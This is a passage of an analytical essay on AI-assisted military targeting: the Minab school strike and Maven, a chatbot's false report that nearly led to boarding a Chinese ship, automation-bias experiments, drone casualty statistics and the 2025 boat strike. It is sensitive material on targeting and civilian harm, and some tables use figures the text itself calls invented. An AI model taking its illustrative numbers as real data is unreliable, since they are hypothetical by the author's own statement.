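Accounts differ. In March, Albergotti's sources blamed people. They thought the compound had probably been on a list analysts had compiled over decades, and that reviewers had missed small changes in the satellite images. Software that compares images pixel by pixel could have found the new walls, but only if a reviewer had noticed something odd and asked for the comparison. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that it was common to rely on outdated imagery, which also suggests that the problem did not begin with Maven.

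Later reporting supports only part of this account. If analysts noticed the changes in 2019, the main failure was that their observation never reached the target list. More automatic merging might have carried it there.

Cohen describes a further failure in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report from July. Sources told CNN that the databases contained warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". It is unclear whether any warning referred specifically to the school.

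In September, US officials gave another explanation. They said some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven and had expected it to flag old or inconsistent information, according to 凤凰网. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence. EconoTimes cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

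These explanations are compatible. Commanders could have overridden warnings in one system while staff elsewhere took the absence of a warning in Maven to mean that someone had checked the target. Palantir may have described its duties correctly, but nobody would have checked the age of the images if the company, the database managers and the planners each expected someone else to do it. A recommendation from Maven could also have made an old entry look new, since anyone who saw the school suggested as a target might reasonably have assumed that the software had found recent evidence.

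Speed made checking harder. US forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day with Maven's help, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). That averages one every 86 seconds, though people may have had longer to decide on each target because many worked in parallel and most of the fixed targets had probably been on lists for years. Even so, looking at a fresh image of every site would have taken a lot of work. Palantir has since changed Maven so that it re-examines the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

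As of 23 October 2026, the Pentagon had not published findings that could settle the matter, according to EconoTimes. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, according to Cohen, but Central Command held on to it. A US official said the case needed further examination because the failures went back years. President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. He later said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a US mistake was the cause, but doubted a report could be conclusive.

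Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That seems likely, but it doesn't establish what that person knew. Someone who saw only a building's coordinates and the label "naval base" could have approved the strike without knowing that the base no longer existed.

### When software writes the description

Vision-language models describe an image or answer questions about it in ordinary sentences. They are more flexible than a detector with a fixed list of classes, and could in principle report "men carrying firewood" even if no developer had anticipated firewood. But the sentence usually comes without a confidence score, and it can be wrong in more ways. A model may leave out a person, add one who is not there, or get the people right and their actions wrong.

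The error rate depends heavily on what testers count. Suppose a description of a courtyard makes ten separate claims, each with a 95 percent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, all ten are right only 60 percent of the time. A developer could report the first figure and a critic the second for the same model. Neither figure distinguishes a wrong colour from a missed child, though only the missed child is likely to change a decision to strike.

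Aerial images leave such a model a lot to guess. When it writes "two men" about figures 13 pixels tall, it may be relying on what usually appears in similar images, as a screener may. Asking "What weapon is the man carrying?" can make this worse because it assumes there is a weapon, unlike "Is the man carrying anything?" An officer who reads only the answer cannot tell which question the analyst asked.

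Text alone can mislead in the same way. In spring 2026, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly indicated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, according to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at Special Operations Command had given a chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined open sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, according to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026). Like the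 red diamond on a map, the format looked the same whatever the quality of the evidence behind it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts had always failed to question their sources, but that AI made it easier to be confident with "much less visibility into where the data is coming from". Military aircraft were already in the air when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the mistake.

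## Do people correct a machine's identification or follow it?

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how often people catch a machine's mistakes by giving them AI advice that was sometimes wrong. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI wrongly identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

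### Cadets, the public and an aircraft

Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep their answer or change it. The researchers described this source as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing, and decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

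The main comparison uses only the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the three features. Cadets switched to a wrong identification in 20 of 516 rounds with AI advice (3.9 percent), and the public in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 percent). Because about half of this advice was right and could not mislead anyone, Kahn and colleagues also analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, trust in AI and background in AI. In those rounds, the adjusted rate of switching to a wrong identification was 8.3 percent for cadets (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 percent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

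It is unclear what made the cadets better at this. The researchers suggest that West Point's teaching on AI and high-stakes decisions helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, but once the analysis took into account which group people belonged to, a person's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The groups also differed in other ways. The public came from nine countries and took part in 2022, whereas the cadets all attended one American academy and took part in 2025, when AI tools were much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, which earned them a small course bonus, so the keener ones may be overrepresented.

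The cadets may also have tried harder. In the practice rounds, where there was no time limit and nothing was hidden, they got 77 percent right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than chance. People who are guessing have little reason to keep their answer when given conflicting advice.

The cadets were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits but more doubtful about its accuracy. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of the time, against 4.6). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust. Listening more to a tested system is sensible, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more reliable than the other.

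### The nine-country experiment

The public's answers came from an earlier experiment. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn gave the same task to 9,000 adults in countries including the United States, China, Russia and Sweden. The researchers expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They thought people who knew nothing about it would distrust it, and those who knew a lot would recognise when to check it.

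The results roughly followed this pattern. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 percent, and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. But these figures count all changes, including those that corrected a mistake. The estimate for the most knowledgeable people is also shaky, because only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

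Another result is better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased. People who were more skilled at the task also changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice round right did so 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

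Experiments with ordinary volunteers may exaggerate how easily a machine would mislead military personnel. Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for the military here, since fairly junior personnel identify aircraft and there was no reason to expect them to do it differently. But in the West Point results, even a public sample matched for age and education followed wrong advice about twice as often as the cadets did.

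### A robot that guessed

The highest figures come from such volunteers. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) presented their task as a simulation of drone warfare and showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight aerial images of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, and participants then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

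The participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random. They reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications when it disagreed with them and 1.2 percent when it agreed. Their first answers were 72.1 percent accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent in the trials where the robot disagreed. It disagreed in half of the trials, so accuracy over the whole session probably fell by about half as much, to around 63 percent.

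The second experiment, with 423 people online, produced a larger effect. Participants reversed 67.3 percent of identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy in those trials fell from 65.0 to 41.3 percent. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 67.9 percent of identifications for an animated humanoid and 65.1 percent for a plain machine that displayed its identifications in a text box. Military software, which usually displays a label or a symbol, would therefore not need a human face or voice to be persuasive.

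Following the robot could be reasonable for a participant who believed it was more accurate than they were. Suppose a participant is right 72 percent of the time and believes that the robot is right 80 percent of the time. When they disagree, the relative chances are 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.224 that the robot is right and 0.72 × 0.20 = 0.144 that the participant is. On that belief, the robot is right in 61 percent of these cases, so the participant should switch. But the robot was guessing. It had warned participants that it could make mistakes, but they could not discover that it was guessing because they never learned which answers were correct. A crew using new software may have the same difficulty if nobody can establish afterwards who was in the car.

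People were selective about following the robot. They were less likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "civilian". Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it from the start.

The robot's agreement also raised participants' confidence by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although its opinions were random and so provided no evidence. Software that makes the same mistake as the crew could reassure them in a similar way.

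Holbrook and colleagues wanted people to make uncertain decisions that felt serious, and did not set out to model real targeting. Their participants had to remember a symbol that had disappeared. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and a drone crew can usually keep watching the video. Relying on memory may be one reason the robot was so persuasive. But participants in all these aircraft and robot experiments had committed to an answer before they received advice, whereas a crew whose display already labels a truck as hostile may never form a separate opinion.

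### Wrong labels and missing ones

Acting on a machine's wrong advice is called an error of commission, as when software labels a shovel as a rifle and the crew believe it. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the machine did not flag it. For example, the software might draw no box around a child in a doorway, and nobody looks there. The staff at Central Command who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated information about the school in Minab would have made an error of omission.

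The West Point experiment could not test omissions, because participants who received no advice had no chance to reconsider, so the low figure for the cadets is not evidence that they would notice what a machine had missed. Holbrook and colleagues' experiments could not test omissions either, because the robot always gave an opinion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier research in aviation and monitoring tasks found both kinds of error.

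Omissions also take more work to catch. In the earlier example of a detector that scans 10,000 vehicles, a reviewer could check every alert by looking at about 209 vehicles. To find out whether the detector had missed a target, the reviewer would have to look at the other 9,791.

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took a little extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

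People have little reason to check a machine that is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Someone who checks 50 labels and finds them all correct may reasonably decide to check fewer. These invented figures show how checking less can cancel out most of the benefit of a better machine.

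| Machine and user | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Share the user catches | Wrong labels that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate machine, careful user | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| More accurate machine, careful user | 20 | 80% | 4 |
| More accurate machine, relaxed user | 20 | 20% | 16 |

The machine in the last row makes a fifth as many mistakes as the one in the first row, but almost as many get through. If the user stopped checking the better machine altogether, all 20 of its mistakes would get through, the same number as get through when the user checks the worse machine.

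People may also follow a machine because their organisation expects them to. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this partly to faults in the automated systems for tracking and identifying aircraft, and partly to an established practice of leaving the automated settings on. An operator who follows such a practice may be obeying instructions, which training about automation bias would not change.

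### Rejecting good advice

People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct identification. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this and relied on their own wrong judgement. Researchers use the term algorithm aversion for people's tendency to choose their own judgement over a machine's advice, even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. A drone crew would make this mistake if they dismissed software that had correctly marked a figure as a child, much as the crew over Uruzgan disputed the human screeners' report.

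Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4 percent of rounds for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public. They conclude that people rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

These percentages are probably much too high. They appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice, but the advice was correct in only about half of those rounds. If so, the cadets kept their answer in almost nine out of ten rounds with correct advice. Given how well they did in practice, many of them must already have chosen the correct answer and had nothing to reject. The researchers also acknowledge they cannot tell distrust of the AI from ordinary confidence in a first answer. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that cadets followed wrong advice less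 often than the public, but little evidence of how often either group rejected good advice.

In the larger survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people changed their answers more often for a human adviser than for an AI when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. The reverse was true when they were told that the adviser was still in testing, so the survey does not suggest a general dislike of machines.

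A high rejection rate can be right when most alerts are false, as they were for the detector that scanned 10,000 vehicles. The harm from a wrong rejection also depends on the advice. A crew may kill civilians if it ignores a correct warning about them, or leave troops exposed if it ignores one about an attacker, and an overall rejection rate counts both errors the same way.

### Pathologists and tumour cells

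Most participants in these experiments had no professional experience of reading images. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 people who did, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later they assessed the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each session, they had ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI was a real system, highly accurate on about half of the images but with substantial errors on the rest.

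The AI reduced the average error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 percent, a threshold that matters for a genetic test. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 29 moved to the correct side in line with correct advice, while 38 (about 7 percent) moved to the wrong side in line with wrong advice.

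Average accuracy can therefore improve even when wrong advice makes more yes-or-no decisions wrong than right advice corrects. Participants gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one. Someone who had said 20 percent and then saw the AI's estimate of 40 percent might settle on 29 percent, crossing the threshold. A strike decision also has a threshold, and a small shift matters most when the crew are already close to firing.

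The percentages from these experiments count different things, so they do not show which group was the most easily misled.

| Participants | Result | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets | 8.3% switched to the wrong answer | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Similar members of the public | 18.2% switched to the wrong answer | Easier rounds with wrong AI advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues, first experiment | 58.3% reversed their answer | Disagreements, whether the robot was right or wrong |
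| Holbrook and colleagues, second experiment | 67.3% reversed their answer | Disagreements, whether the robot was right or wrong |
| Pathology professionals | 7% went from right to wrong | All estimates with AI, including those where it was right |

The pathologists' figure would be higher if it were calculated only from the cases in which the AI could have misled them. But some of the 38 changes, and some of the 29 corrections, may have had nothing to do with the AI. People's estimates vary from day to day, and no comparison group assessed the images twice without help.

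Time pressure did not make these harmful changes more frequent. They occurred in 19 of the 280 estimates made with a countdown and 19 of the 280 made without one. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. More experienced participants relied less on the AI, which probably protected them from some of its mistakes, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that these participants may also have underused good advice.

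### From the laboratory to a drone crew

The pathology results suggest that professional skill does not remove the problem. The pathologists saw the AI's estimate while they were still deciding, which is closer to working with labelled video than the aircraft and robot experiments were. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, also warn that automation bias can lead knowledgeable users into obvious errors. A trained screener would probably also be influenced by an on-screen label, though perhaps less than a beginner, and might make larger mistakes when short of time.

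The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to drone targeting. A pathologist estimates a quantity in a still image of tissue, whereas a screener may have to judge the intentions of a moving person who may be trying to hide. Drone crews also work in teams. A colleague could catch a mistake, or could repeat the software's label over the radio and seem to confirm it independently. The experiments were also short, and the advice in them was wrong far more often than most armed forces would knowingly accept. The review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that crews who spent months with software that was nearly always right would check it less.

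Using AI for a long time may also weaken people's ability to check its identifications. According to Bengio and colleagues, one study found that clinicians were about 6 percent worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they started using it.

Trained military analysts are hard to study in large numbers. *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations* (2026) reports a pilot study with four image analysts from the Brazilian Air Force and notes that very few people have the required training and experience. If four analysts each judged 20 images and made the same kind of mistake as the pathologists in 7 percent of cases, there would be only five or six mistakes, and one tired analyst could have made most of them.

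## Does watching from above protect civilians or endanger them?

Drone crews who misread a picture can kill people they would have spared if they had known more. But armies rarely have the option of full knowledge. Without the drone, they might send a faster aircraft whose crew has less time to look, send soldiers, or not attack at all. Watching from above could be safer for civilians than some of these options and more dangerous than others.

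### The case for watching

A drone can stay over one place for longer than a crewed aircraft, and a whole team can study its video. Lewis and Vavrichek (2016) count both as advantages in *Rethinking the Drone War*, although Larry Lewis, who analysed civilian casualties for the US military, is a leading critic of the claim that drones are "surgical". A crew with hours to spare can learn when a street fills with children and wait until a target has driven away from it. Nobody is shooting at the crew, so they don't need to fire first in self-defence.

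In December 2014, analysts at an air base in Virginia spent four hours on video of a battle near Mosul before they picked out 20 Islamic State positions, which 15 jets then bombed. The geographer Derek Gregory, who runs the Geographical Imaginations site, quotes a reporter's account of this in *Playing a blinder*. Officers told the same reporter that distant analysts still could not match spotters at the front.

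Bradley Strawser and other military ethicists argue that a state has a duty not to expose its own soldiers to unnecessary risk, so it should use a drone if a drone can do the job equally well. The argument can be extended to civilians, because a commander who isn't risking a pilot's life can more easily order a crew to fly lower, look again or call off the strike. The political scientist Avery Plaw wrote in 2012 that keeping unavoidable civilian deaths to a minimum "is what drone strikes do".

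A drone crew's own safety does less to protect civilians when the drone is guarding troops on the ground. At Uruzgan, the crew were in no danger themselves but still treated firing as the cautious choice.

Soldiers on the ground also make mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes commanding a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers with powerful scopes reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos gave permission to fire, the platoon attacked the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The soldiers had a direct view and years of training, but unlike a drone crew, they were tired and under attack.

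Air strikes called in during a battle can be more dangerous for civilians than strikes that follow long surveillance. In May 2009 US Marines supporting an ambushed Afghan force in Farah province called air strikes on the attackers and then on compounds behind them. The strikes killed or injured dozens of civilians. Hours of watching might have revealed the families in those compounds, though it would have helped little if they had all stayed indoors.

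The defenders' best evidence would be a count of strikes that crews called off because they saw civilians, but nobody seems to have published one. There are individual accounts, such as the Air Force lieutenant's story of stopping a strike when a child came out of a building. Databases of completed strikes leave out strikes that were called off, so they miss much of whatever protection watching provides.

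### The critics' argument

Some objections to the aerial view apply even when the images are clear. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued in the 1980s that every view comes from a particular position, and that people who claim to see everything from nowhere avoid responsibility for their way of seeing. The philosopher Judith Butler applied a similar idea to the 1991 Gulf War, which television audiences watched partly through cameras on bombs. Butler argued that such pictures both record a war and help a society wage it while staying far from the damage.

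Gregory argues that what people see in a video depends on where they sit and on what their training and politics have taught them to expect. At Uruzgan, viewers at different sites interpreted the same video differently and never reached a shared understanding of it. Gregory also objects to terms such as "convoy" and "military-aged male", which suggest an enemy before anyone has looked closely, even though they sound neutral. Queisner adds that images in remote warfare have become "a precondition for action", because the crew learn almost everything about their surroundings through the sensors.

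Together, these ideas describe a loop. Suppose an army decides that most men of fighting age in a certain valley are insurgents, and sends a drone there. The crew see men of fighting age, some of whom do things that look suspicious. A strike kills five, and the army records them as insurgents because they were men of fighting age in that valley. The next commander reads the record and concludes that the valley is full of insurgents. Everyone may have acted in good faith, but the army's original assumption helped produce the evidence for it.

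#### What can be tested

Researchers can check each step of this loop, and there is good evidence for the last one. According to Lewis and Vavrichek, misidentification caused most of the incidents in Afghanistan in which US forces harmed civilians, and the military at first counted the misidentified victims as enemies. Later reviews corrected some of these counts, and US forces began inspecting strike sites on foot when they could. In Pakistan they had few people on the ground to do so. Press reports in 2012 described a US practice of counting all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence proved otherwise after their deaths. Lewis points out that the law of war requires forces to presume that people are civilians when there is doubt.

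Estimates of civilian deaths depend heavily on whether people of unknown status are counted as civilians. The New America Foundation, a think tank, recorded 370 US drone strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2013. Its records show 258 confirmed civilian deaths, with at least one in 9 percent of strikes. Including people of unknown status raises the figures to 456 deaths and 20 percent of strikes.

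The earlier steps depend on how crews interpret what they see, and long watching could work against civilians there. Suppose an innocent man does something that looks suspicious in 5 percent of the hours in which a crew watches him. The chance that he does so at least once is 5 percent after one hour, 34 percent after eight and 71 percent after 24. Watching for longer protects him only if the crew also counts the uneventful hours in his favour. A crew that remembers only the suspicious hour will be more confident and more often wrong than a crew that left early.

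Soldiers on the ground also sort people into categories. In Iraq, they often killed civilians in what the military calls escalation-of-force incidents, in which troops fire at people who approach them and seem threatening. To show that the view from above makes this worse, researchers would have to compare how people judge the same scene from the air and from the ground.

#### What a count cannot settle

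Other parts of the argument concern meaning and power. A crew can watch a family for days, but the family cannot see the crew, ask what they suspect, or explain why a cousin has brought a shovel. This inequality would remain even if the crew never made a mistake, so objections to it don't depend on the error rate.

Likewise, a high error rate would not prove Butler right about how pictures sustain a war, because poor training or a bad radio link could cause the same errors. The test of Butler's claim is how well it explains the way people talk about and support wars. It's a mistake to dismiss the claim for lacking numbers or to cite it as evidence of how often crews misidentify people.

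### Drones and crewed aircraft in Afghanistan

The best-known figure in this debate comes from a classified study by Lewis for the US military, covering Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. Lewis found that drone strikes were about ten times as likely as strikes by crewed aircraft to cause civilian casualties per engagement, but the number of casualties per incident was about the same.

Press coverage wrongly reported this as ten times as many casualties. Lewis told Gregory that an engagement is any use of force against a target, and an incident is an engagement that harms civilians. The figures in this table are invented, but they fit the published result. Drones accounted for about 5 to 6 percent of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan in that period, and the table gives them a similar share of engagements.

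| Aircraft | Engagements | Incidents | Casualties per incident | Total casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 1,000 | 10 (1%) | 4 | 40 |
| Drones | 60 | 6 (10%) | 4 | 24 |

The drones are ten times as risky each time they fire but cause fewer casualties in all.

Just Security has noted that only the study's executive summary is public, so outsiders cannot check how many incidents the tenfold figure is based on. If drones caused only a handful of those incidents, one or two more or fewer would change the figure considerably.

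It is also unclear from the summary whether Lewis compared similar missions. Suppose that strikes on houses harm civilians 12 percent of the time and strikes on fighters in the open 0.5 percent of the time, whichever aircraft carries them out. If 80 percent of drone strikes but only 4 percent of crewed strikes hit houses, drone strikes would harm civilians 9.7 percent of the time and crewed strikes just under 1 percent. The whole tenfold difference would then come from the choice of targets. Differences between missions probably explain some of the gap, but they would have to be extreme to explain all of it.

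Comparing drones with crewed aircraft also doesn't separate watched targets from unwatched ones, because many crewed aircraft attacked targets that a drone had followed for hours, as the helicopters did at Uruzgan. A mistake that began with a drone's video could therefore count against the crewed aircraft.

Lewis warned that the rate might not recur in other places and years. He and Sarah Holewinski, who then headed the Center for Civilians in Conflict, attributed it partly to the limited training that drone operators and analysts had received in how to avoid harming civilians. The figure is strong evidence against the claim that drones are inherently precise, but because training has little to do with the aircraft, it is much weaker evidence that they are inherently dangerous.

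A second comparison has a different weakness, a very poor official count of the civilians killed by crewed aircraft. An analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations used US government figures for 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities between 2009 and 2015. Officials put the number of civilians killed at 64 to 116, or about 0.19 per strike at the midpoint. The analysis presents this as a check, using only official data, on an earlier finding that drone strikes in such places were far less precise than crewed air strikes in Iraq and Syria. But the Pentagon at first said it knew of no civilian casualties in those two countries, after roughly 1,000 strikes. In January 2015 it announced that it had looked into 18 allegations and found 13 of them not credible. Undercounting the deaths would make crewed strikes look more precise than they were.

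### The same drones under stricter rules

Comparing strikes by the same kind of aircraft over time avoids some of these problems. The US drone campaign in Pakistan used similar aircraft and missiles throughout, but the share of strikes that killed civilians fell steeply. The table shows the two counts that Lewis and Vavrichek use, the second of which includes people of unknown status as civilians.

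| Period | Bureau of Investigative Journalism | New America Foundation, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2008 | 64% | 70% |
| 2008 to 2009 | 34% | 32% |
| From 2010 | 13% | 14% |

Both counts depend heavily on press reports from areas that few reporters could visit, so their agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Still, counting errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall. Lewis concludes that the aircraft matters less than the whole process, including planning, training, rules for opening fire and learning from earlier mistakes.

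*Double Standards* (2021) studies one of those rules separately. In May 2013 President Obama announced that no strike would go ahead without "near-certainty" that it would not kill or injure civilians. Officials told the researchers that they had begun to apply this standard about two years earlier. The paper uses a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change at a cut-off date, and finds one at about that time. It estimates that the policy prevented 12 civilian deaths a month, or two casualties per strike.

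The size of this effect is hard to reconcile with the Bureau's data, in which about one civilian died for every two strikes from 2010 onwards. Average civilian deaths per strike cannot fall by two unless they start at two or more, so the estimate may rest on an unusually deadly few months before the change. The method also cannot separate the policy's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, such as the choice of targets. It is easier to believe that the policy reduced civilian deaths than that it reduced them by this much. If it did reduce them, crews with much the same view of the ground killed fewer civilians when their superiors demanded more certainty.

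A fall in the share of strikes that kill civilians doesn't guarantee fewer civilian deaths. Ann Rogers, who wrote about Israel's 2014 war in Gaza, argues that drones endanger civilians partly because they are accurate and expose their users to so little risk. She says commanders therefore use them more often, over longer periods and against people they would once have left alone. In Pakistan, the share of strikes that killed civilians fell to about a fifth of its earlier level, so a fivefold increase in strikes would have cancelled the gain. The number of strikes did rise, from very few before 2008 to a peak in 2010.

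Gregory thinks Rogers is too ready to accept the Israeli military's word that its attacks were discriminating. The point about numbers still holds if Gregory is right, because more strikes at a higher error rate would be even worse for civilians. But whether extra strikes endanger civilians overall depends on what would have happened without the drone. They might still save lives if the drone replaced an artillery barrage, whereas each one added a risk if the alternative was no attack.

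### Does distance make killing easier?

In 2010 Philip Alston, a UN investigator, warned that crews thousands of miles from the battlefield might develop a "Playstation" mentality to killing. Campaigners wrote that operators saw "mere blips on screens" instead of human beings.

In an essay in *Dronedeutung* (2017), a special issue of a philosophy journal, Edney-Browne compares this with surveys of drone crews' health. One study of 709 US drone pilots found that about one in 12 had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling between 2003 and 2011, a rate not significantly different from that of pilots of crewed aircraft. In another, 5 percent of 670 drone pilots had symptoms that put them at high risk of post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 1 percent of 751 other pilots. A 2014 survey of 1,084 drone operators found that 4.3 percent had clinically significant symptoms, near the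 bottom of the range of 4 to 18 percent for troops returning from the battlefield.

These numbers are hard to reconcile with the idea that operators feel nothing. They may also be too low, since a diagnosis can damage a military career and military psychologists often asked the questions. But the surveys did not measure numbness towards the people on the screen. They also linked distress to long hours and changing shifts, which would wear down even someone who never fired a missile. An operator exhausted by night work could still be indifferent to a stranger's death. Being deeply upset by a death also might not make an operator any less likely to misidentify the next person.

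In an essay meant to encourage research, Edney-Browne speculates that long surveillance can build empathy with the people being watched, and that operators may come to feel the equipment as part of their own bodies, so that killing with it affects them more. Caroline Holmqvist, a scholar of war whom Edney-Browne quotes, calls the comparison with video games "often simplistic" because the war is also real for the people at the screen. Critics of aerial surveillance therefore disagree about whether it numbs the watcher. The philosopher Grégoire Chamayou argues that stories of suffering operators make killing seem heroic when only one side is in danger.

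Gregory's explanation is the most useful here because it is based on whom the operators feel close to. Drone crews like to say that they are 18 inches from the battlefield, the distance from the eye to the screen. They also talk to the soldiers they protect, hear the fear in their voices and feel responsible for them, but they never talk to the villagers. In Gregory's view, this closeness to one side inclines crews to see almost anything an Afghan does near the soldiers as hostile. This would explain how the same person could be distressed by the work and quick to see a threat. It also suggests that sharper video would not help much, since crews would see more detail but know the villagers no better. The Uruzgan transcript fits this explanation, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

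### Two men on an overturned boat

If misreading came mainly from poor images and haste, people with a clear recording and plenty of time should agree on what it shows. A US attack at sea offers a partial test. On 2 September 2025, a missile hit a small boat in the Caribbean that officials accused of carrying drugs, killing nine people. Two survivors climbed onto the upturned hull and waved while an American aircraft filmed them. Turse (2025) reports in *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* that after some 45 minutes, Admiral Frank Bradley, then head of Joint Special Operations Command, ordered another strike, which killed them both.

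Members of Congress watched the video at closed briefings in December. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, saw an attack on "shipwrecked sailors" who had no means of moving and could not continue their mission, as Lillis, Kim and colleagues report in *‘One of the most troubling things I’ve seen’*. Rick Crawford, the committee's Republican chairman, thought the second strike was justified. In a clip broadcast by PBS News Hour, the Republican senator Tom Cotton told reporters he had seen two survivors trying to turn the boat back over "so they could stay in the fight".

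Himes and Cotton could be describing the same movements. A man pushing at an upturned hull would look much the same from the air whether he wanted to save the cargo or avoid drowning. Himes agreed that the men had been carrying drugs. He and Cotton differed over what the survivors intended and whether they still counted as fighters, and a recording cannot show either.

People also disagreed about what the waving meant. Five people familiar with Bradley's briefings told Turse that the men must have been signalling to the aircraft for help, rescue or surrender. A US official who knew Bradley's thinking said the admiral had not taken it for a "two-arm surrender". Bradley had consulted the command's senior lawyer before the strike and, according to one lawmaker, said that the lawyer had judged it lawful. He had time to decide, he could see the men, and nobody in the room was in danger.

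More information corrected defence officials' earlier claim that the survivors had radioed for help, which would have supported the idea that they were still taking part. The Week's *Boat strike footage rattles some lawmakers* reports that they made no such call. Cotton nevertheless called the strikes "entirely lawful and needful".

NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, found that opinions of the footage divided largely along party lines. Party loyalty is an obvious explanation, though Himes also said he respected Bradley, according to the Associated Press' *Rep. Himes calls video of Sept. 2 boat strike* (2025). The effect of the footage alone is hard to isolate because the lawmakers heard the admiral's account along with it. They also knew what their parties wanted them to say, so their statements may differ from what they privately saw. A year later, the government had still not released the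 video of the second strike, so the public could not judge it.

The boat campaign is also the clearest recent example of deciding in advance who counts as a civilian. By September 2026 it had killed at least 227 people in nearly 70 strikes, according to Democracy Now!'s *Went to Sea and Never Came Back* (2026), and the government had not publicly named any of them. Some families believe that the dead include fishermen, but a Pentagon report on civilian casualties counted no civilians among those killed in the boat strikes it covered (Turse, *Total Whitewash*, 2026). Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, and others argue that the administration is unlawfully treating civilians as enemy combatants. If everyone on a suspected drug boat is defined as a combatant, the count of civilian deaths will be zero however good the images are.

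### Kherson

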